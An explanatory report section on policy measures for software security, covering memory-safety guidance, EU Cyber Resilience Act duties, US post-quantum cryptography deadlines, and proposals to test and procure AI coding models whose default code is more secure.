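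CISA and the FBI came closest to setting a deadline, in a list of bad practices for software makers. Crouse (2024), in *Software Makers Encouraged to Stop Using C/C++ by 2026*, reports that the first version of the list gave companies until 1 January 2026 to comply with its advice on memory safety. In the January 2025 version, the agencies call it dangerous to start a new product line for critical infrastructure in C or C++ when a memory-safe alternative is readily available. But CISA (2025) describes this guidance as voluntary. A limited search found no count of companies that had published a memory-safety roadmap by the 2026 date.

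This guidance can influence coding models through the companies that follow it, although none of it sets rules for the models themselves. A team that has promised to write all new components in Rust can include that commitment in the instruction file its agents read, and the agents' default language then matters much less.

### Purchasing rules and liability

A government can also refuse to buy insecure software. From 2022, the White House budget office, OMB, required federal agencies to have their software suppliers state that they followed NIST's practices for secure development. Mondaq's *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* reports that OMB withdrew this requirement in January 2026, calling the process unproven and burdensome. An executive order of June 2025 had already cancelled large parts of an earlier cybersecurity order, although it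 also required NIST to develop guidance demonstrating secure development in practice.

OMB's criticism was partly fair. A supplier can truthfully state that it trains its staff and reviews its code while its coding agents keep writing log injection flaws. The buyer would learn more from testing the finished software. But the old requirement set the same minimum standard for every federal supplier, and a policy that lets each agency judge its own risks sends a weaker signal to the market.

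Liability law could make software companies pay for the harm their products cause. In the United States, software licences usually exclude most such claims. The Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy proposed a law to limit these exclusions. *CISA updates bad practices guide for product security based on stakeholder input* (Livesay, 2025) reports that people in the industry saw CISA's list of bad practices as a possible basis for software liability. A limited search found no federal law that followed.

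The EU has gone further. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product, and a lack of security can make a product defective. People who are injured or whose property is damaged don't have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. The directive also covers the destruction or corruption of private data, but it doesn't treat a leak as destruction. If a thief copies Maria's record through an SQL injection flaw, she would probably have to claim under data protection law instead. The directive is therefore a stronger incentive for makers of cars and medical devices than for makers of customer databases.

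### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The broadest binding law on software security is the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most hardware and software sold in the EU, including routers, toys and phone apps. The Act came into force on 10 December 2024, and its main duties apply from 11 December 2027, according to Bright Defense's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 2026 Reporting Deadline*. Manufacturers will have to design products for an appropriate level of security, sell them with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities, and fix new vulnerabilities during a support period that normally lasts at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

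The Act applies equally to code written by people and by models. Models often choose library versions with publicly known vulnerabilities. From December 2027, a manufacturer that ships such a version will break the law if attackers can exploit the vulnerability in that product. That will give manufacturers a good reason to buy coding tools that check versions, or to add the check themselves.

The Act doesn't require any particular language. A company can keep writing C if it can show that the product is secure enough, so the effect on memory safety will depend partly on technical standards, still in preparation, that will detail how to meet the Act's general requirements. In July 2026 the European Commission published a draft that would push the deadlines for these standards back two months, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard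 Deadlines Back*. The Act's own dates did not move, so manufacturers would have less time between seeing the standards and having to comply.

Some duties already apply. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that a vulnerability in their product is being actively exploited, and a full notification within 72 hours. They must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These duties add to the burden of leaving flaws in a product, but only after attackers have found them.

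The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies mainly to new products. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that, apart from the reporting duties, the Act generally covers a product sold before 11 December 2027 only if the manufacturer substantially modifies it afterwards. The reporting duties apply to older products too, even unsupported ones, but manufacturers don't have to search those products for flaws.

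The Act also leaves out most open-source software that nobody sells, which makes up much of the public code in training corpora. It reaches some of that code indirectly, because a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in an open-source component must tell the component's maintainers and share any fix it has written. Some of those fixes should end up in public repositories and then in later corpora.

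Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement* reports that an EU provision linking the AI Act's security requirement to the Cyber Resilience Act became applicable on 2 August 2026. The AI Act's requirement covers the security of high-risk AI systems themselves, so it doesn't set a standard for the code a model writes for its users.

### Post-quantum deadlines

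The move to post-quantum cryptography shows what a government can do when it names a replacement and sets a date. RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography are entrenched because they work, nearly everything uses them, and a company that switches early gains little until the systems it communicates with switch too.

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14412 (Federal Register, 2026). It requires OMB to make federal agencies use post-quantum key agreement in their most important systems by 31 December 2030, and post-quantum digital signatures in those systems by 31 December 2031. Three days after the signing, OMB told agencies to migrate in phases and submit their plans (Kelley, 2026, *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption*).

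Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes the order as moving the federal deadline for completing the transition from 2035 to 2030. But the order's deadlines apply only to high-value and high-impact systems, and it allows an extra year for signatures. It also depends on funding from Congress and gives outsiders no right to sue an agency that misses the dates.

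Military, intelligence and similar networks, which US law calls national security systems, have their own timetable. The NSA (2026) said in October that new commercial products for these networks must be able to support post-quantum algorithms from 2027, and that by 2030 agencies should phase out older systems that can't. A product could meet this rule with the new algorithms installed but switched off. Otto describes a stricter rule that requires new purchases to use the algorithms from 1 January.

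On 2 December the NSA (2026) told the owners and suppliers of these networks to speed up immediately, because AI companies had disclosed discoveries that weaken some cryptography now in use and because adversaries are collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. The agency was especially concerned about hardware that checks whether a device's firmware is genuine. The algorithm for that check may be impossible to change after purchase, so a device bought with the wrong one may need replacing. In a statement quoted by Otto, US agencies said the discoveries did not pose an immediate and widespread threat.

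The executive order could also reach private companies through their government contracts. It tells the council that writes federal purchasing rules to propose a rule within 180 days, by about 19 December 2026. The rule would require covered contractors to meet NIST's cryptographic standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030. CISA must publish guidance on a "cryptographic bill of materials", a list of the cryptography in a product that software can check automatically.

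Memory safety has no comparable timetable, partly because it is harder to add to existing software and to check. Many programs can get post-quantum key agreement by updating a shared library such as OpenSSL, and an inspector can often see from a connection which algorithm it uses. Replacing C means changing the program itself, and a buyer may not have the source code. A purchasing rule would be easier to apply to new components, and suppliers could list the languages each one contains in a bill of materials.

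### Measures aimed at coding models

Governments could also try to change the code that models write. A limited search found no government that requires coding models to meet a security standard, and no official proposal for any of the four measures below. The 2024 White House report comes closest by calling for better ways to measure software security.

Governments could require developers to publish security test results for the code each new model writes by default. The EU's AI Act sets a precedent for compulsory disclosure by requiring developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. But that summary wouldn't show buyers how often a model's code is vulnerable. It would be more useful to publish the share of ordinary requests for which the model's code both works and is secure, broken down by programming language and type of weakness. Developers would also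 have to state which coding tool and settings they used in the tests.

The number of tasks would matter too. If a model's true rate is 60%, random variation can move its score on 80 tasks by about 11 percentage points either way, at 95% confidence. With 1,000 tasks, the margin falls to about three points. A buyer comparing two models on a small test could easily choose the worse one.

Public test sets would let buyers compare models on the same tests. Several good ones exist, but some come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. A public body such as NIST could maintain a neutral set and fill gaps in research, for example by recording which cryptographic algorithms models use by default, or whether they write firmware in C when Rust would also work.

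Developers might train their models on a public test, which would raise scores without making other code safer. The body running the test could publish half of the tasks, keep the other half secret and replace some of both each year. A model that scored much higher on the published half would probably have learned those particular tasks.

Purchasing conditions would give vendors a commercial reason to improve their results. An agency could refuse to buy a coding tool unless a minimum share of its solutions to hidden tests were both functional and secure. It could also require the tool to check library versions against a current list, since models choose much safer versions when they have one. Stricter security would sometimes cost more because threat models and security reviews need extra computing.

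Governments could also pay for more secure code in languages that are rare in the training data. DARPA's TRACTOR programme funds research on translating C to Rust, which should produce Rust code as well as better tools. A British programme took a different route to memory safety. According to CISA, it combined £70 million of government money with £117 million from industry to develop CHERI, a processor design that blocks many memory errors in existing C programs.

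Paying for large amounts of new code would be poor value, though, because a curator can double a language's weight for almost nothing by using the existing code twice. If a language makes up 1% of a corpus of 4.9 trillion tokens, doubling its share would take about 50 billion new tokens, or 5 billion lines at ten tokens a line. Even at the 2 cents a line that Intel's team paid for a faulty first translation, that would cost $100 million.

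Governments would get more for their money by funding things that reweighting training data can't supply, such as realistic programming tasks with functional tests and attacks. Model developers could use these tasks for post-training in Rust and other languages that some training environments don't support. Governments could also pay maintainers to fix widely copied examples and write safe libraries for devices that still depend on C.

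### Cost, old systems and the wrong choice

Companies object that these changes are expensive, and the agencies agree. CISA expects a move to memory-safe languages to take years of planning and significant investment. But the agencies reply that keeping unsafe languages is expensive too, because manufacturers and customers keep paying for memory errors. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA and CISA Urge Adoption of Memory Safe Languages for Safety* adds that the agencies consider the problems of speed and compatibility solvable. Their reply is more convincing for new code than for old code that works well and that attackers can't reach.

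Old systems also present technical obstacles. According to the 2025 guidance quoted in ITPro's *Want to build more secure software?*, memory-unsafe languages sometimes "remain practical necessities". Factory equipment and small devices may have too little memory or no suitable compiler. For programs that can't change, CISA suggests putting a memory-safe program in front to check all incoming data, or using hardware that detects memory errors. One such hardware feature, Arm's Memory Tagging Extension, slows programs by an estimated 1% to 2%. These measures limit the damage but leave the old code in place, so they may also reduce the pressure to replace it.

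Officials can also choose the wrong technology. In the 1980s the US Defense Department began to require Ada, a language it had commissioned, for much of its software. Ada prevents many memory errors, so it was a reasonable choice for security. But the commercial market settled on C and C++, which had more tools and programmers, and the department dropped its requirement in 1997. Even a very large buyer may be unable to shift a market when increasing returns strongly favor another technology.

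The 2023 guide avoids this risk by recommending memory-safe languages in general and stating that no single one suits every purpose. The Cyber Resilience Act goes further by setting requirements only for the product. Such rules let companies adopt better methods as they appear, but compliance is harder to check than with a rule that names a language.

Cryptography needs common standards because both ends of a connection must use the same algorithm, so officials have to choose. Their choice already looks less certain than it did. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced jointly do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, but Otto reports that Anthropic released other research that week that weakens the mathematics behind two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Anthropic said the method did not break either standard in practice, but that the company was "somewhat less confident" in them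 over the long run.

The usual answer is crypto-agility, which means building systems so that their owners can replace an algorithm without redesigning everything else. The NSA tells buyers to make sure new equipment has enough memory and processing power for future algorithms. Systems can also combine ML-KEM with an older method, so that an attacker has to break both. NIST's third standard, SLH-DSA, relies on different mathematics. These precautions make a wrong choice less harmful, but they aren't a reason to wait, because the older algorithms face the more serious known threats.

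### Reaching enough new code

A measure's effect depends on how much new code it covers and how much of that code it makes safer. In the illustrative model with an amplification exponent of 2, an outside measure has to secure more than 17% of new code to end lock-in. A purchasing rule that covered 10% of new code would fall short even if every supplier complied, but it could still succeed if suppliers sold the same improved software to everyone. They often do, because maintaining two versions is expensive.

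Voluntary guidance is probably the least effective measure, since it mainly influences companies that already want to change. The Cyber Resilience Act should cover far more code, including the embedded software where C is common and few other measures apply. But it mostly leaves out companies' internal programs, and many online services come under other EU rules. Its main duties don't start until December 2027, and by then agents may have written a large amount of code that the Act will never cover.

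Changing the defaults of the main coding tools could have an effect sooner. If agents wrote 40% of new code, in line with their share of GitHub's pull requests, and better defaults made half of that code secure regardless of what was common in the corpus, the push would be 20%, just above the threshold. Both assumptions are generous, and no known method can secure half of agents' code across all kinds of weakness. The second assumption is more plausible for a single pattern with a known safe alternative, such as the parameterised query.

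Governments could bring about such a change through purchasing conditions, without a new law, because a few companies supply most of the leading models and want government customers. But a supplier could meet the conditions with a special government edition and leave its ordinary product unchanged. To affect the public code that later models learn from, a buyer would have to test the edition everyone else uses, with its default settings.
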